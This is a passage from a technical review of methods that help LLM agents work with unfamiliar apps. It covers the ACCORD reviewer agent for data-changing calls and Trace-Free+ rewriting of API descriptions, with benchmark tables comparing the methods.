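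ACCORD has two parts. The first is a short addition to the prompt, which tells the agent to explore the environment before starting and to inspect real content instead of guessing it. The second is another agent that reviews every call that would change data:

1. Software recognises such calls from the type of web request they make, so nobody has to label them for a new app.
2. The reviewer reads the request, the trajectory and the proposed code, and looks for facts that the main agent has overlooked.
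3. If something is missing, it makes its own calls, which can only read data or documentation.
4. It approves the call or rejects it. After a rejection, the main agent gets instructions on what to look up and tries again.

The reviewer is supposed to point only to evidence in the app, not give its own opinion. This seems to matter, because GPT-5-mini's Test-Challenge score fell from 42.0 to 40.1 when it criticised and revised its own calls. The model often rejected good calls because of false assumptions about the app.

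| Model | Test-Normal before | Test-Normal with ACCORD | Test-Challenge before | Test-Challenge with ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 62.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.1 | 92.3 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 | 81.5 | 63.1 | 69.8 |

These are zero-shot scores, because the agent and the reviewer first encounter Amazon and Gmail during the task. The two commercial models gained more points on Test-Challenge than on Test-Normal. Qwen3.5-27B, the only small model in the table, gained less on Test-Challenge, and its 6.7-point gain is about two standard errors.

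Most of GPT-5-mini's gain on unseen apps came from the additional instructions in the prompt. With those alone, it scored 60.4, and the reviewer added 2.2 points, well within the range of chance. On Test-Normal, the reviewer added six points. A developer should therefore try the instructions first, since they cost almost nothing. They may not work as well on a small model, because advice on how to explore lowered scores in Ashok and colleagues' tests. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the instructions separately on Qwen3.5-27B.

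The reviewer increases the computation each task needs, though the paper doesn't report token use. By the fifteenth change to the data in a Test-Challenge task, GPT-5-mini had made about 203 read calls with ACCORD and 123 without it. The reviewer's calls don't use up the main agent's turns, so ACCORD also gets some exploration that doesn't count toward a turn limit.

The only test on a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters was in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. There, Qwen3.5-9B completed 44 of 109 tasks with a version of ACCORD and 36 without it.

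### Rewriting the documentation

Poor documentation can mislead an agent of any size, as *SilentProbe* showed with commercial APIs. The methods above leave the new app's documentation unchanged, but a developer can often improve it before the agent starts work. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to improve an API's documentation using only its specification.

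To make training examples, the researchers had a language model improve the descriptions of 991 real APIs using general guidelines. They then ran an agent on tasks that used these APIs, worked out why it failed, and added what they had learned to the descriptions. For instance, an agent might fail because a description didn't mention the accepted date format.

The small model learned to turn the original descriptions into the improved ones. Early in training, it usually saw a summary of the agent's attempts as well. This summary was included less often as training went on, so the model had to work out likely problems from the specification. The researchers call the result Trace-Free+ because it needs no traces (records of attempts) for a new API.

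One API in the study scores how walkable a place is. Its original description was just "Get Walk Score", and the explanation of one argument had been copied from a film database. The rewritten version gave the valid ranges for latitude and longitude, explained that two options accept only `1`, and described what the API shouldn't be used for.

Guo and colleagues tested the rewritten descriptions with Qwen3-4B as the agent, before and after fine-tuning it on the 991 training APIs. None of the test APIs appeared in training. StableToolBench contains other APIs from the same large collection, while RestBench's film and music APIs come from outside it. The scores are percentages of requests solved.

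| Agent | Descriptions | StableToolBench | RestBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Original | 37.4 | 54.1 |
| Before fine-tuning | Rewritten | 40.1 | 62.1 |
| After fine-tuning | Original | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| After fine-tuning | Rewritten | 41.8 | 62.9 |

Rewriting the descriptions added eight points on RestBench, while fine-tuning the agent added less than one. The rewritten descriptions helped the fine-tuned agent almost as much as the untrained one, so the two methods seem to fix different problems. But RestBench has only 157 requests, so the eight-point gain is somewhat uncertain.

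A developer may not need a specially trained model to rewrite the descriptions. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, rewriting them using only the general guidelines raised the score on RestBench's music requests from 34.9 to 45.7, compared with 49.3 for Guo and colleagues' trained model. The gap was much larger on the film requests, where the trained model scored 74.9 and the guidelines alone scored 58.0.

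These tests measure whether an agent can choose and call an API, but not how well it explores, because its prompt contained every candidate description. After each step, the software also called the correct API regardless of the agent's choice, so a mistake couldn't affect the next step. In a separate test without this correction, the researchers added up to 150 extra APIs to the prompt, and GPT-4.1's success rate was on average 61% higher, in relative terms, with the rewritten descriptions than with the originals. Clear descriptions therefore seem especially useful when an app has many similar APIs, as Amazon does.

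Nobody has tested Trace-Free+ on AppWorld, where the gain may be smaller because the specifications already state the limits on each argument. The main danger is that the rewriter may invent a limit. If an agent follows this false limit, it may never try a valid call, and no error will reveal the mistake. Before using rewritten documentation, a developer should check new limits against the app's code or test them with calls that only read data.

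### Comparing the methods

The table gives each method's score on unseen apps before and after the help, except where noted. The base models and setups differ, so only scores within the same row can be compared. Without help, Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than the other AppWorld agents in the table did with help.

| Method | Access to the new app before the task | Training | Cost per task | Score on unseen apps |
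|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chosen examples (Gupta and colleagues) | None | None | About 100,000 extra tokens for each added example | GPT-4o: 33.6 → 38.7 |
| SAGE (Wang and colleagues) | Up to two earlier tasks | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | About 17 steps and 1,800 generated tokens | Qwen2.5-32B: 50.1, compared with 40.7 for an ordinary agent trained with reinforcement learning |
| FRESH (Li and colleagues) | None | Only the network that ranks memories | About $0.01 | Gemma-4-26B: 4.3 → 14.6 |
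| ACCORD (Jiang and colleagues) | None | None | Extra model calls before every change | Qwen3.5-27B: 63.1 → 69.8 |
| Trace-Free+ (Guo and colleagues) | Documentation only | Only the rewriter | No extra calls, after one rewrite per API | Qwen3-4B on RestBench: 54.1 → 62.1 |
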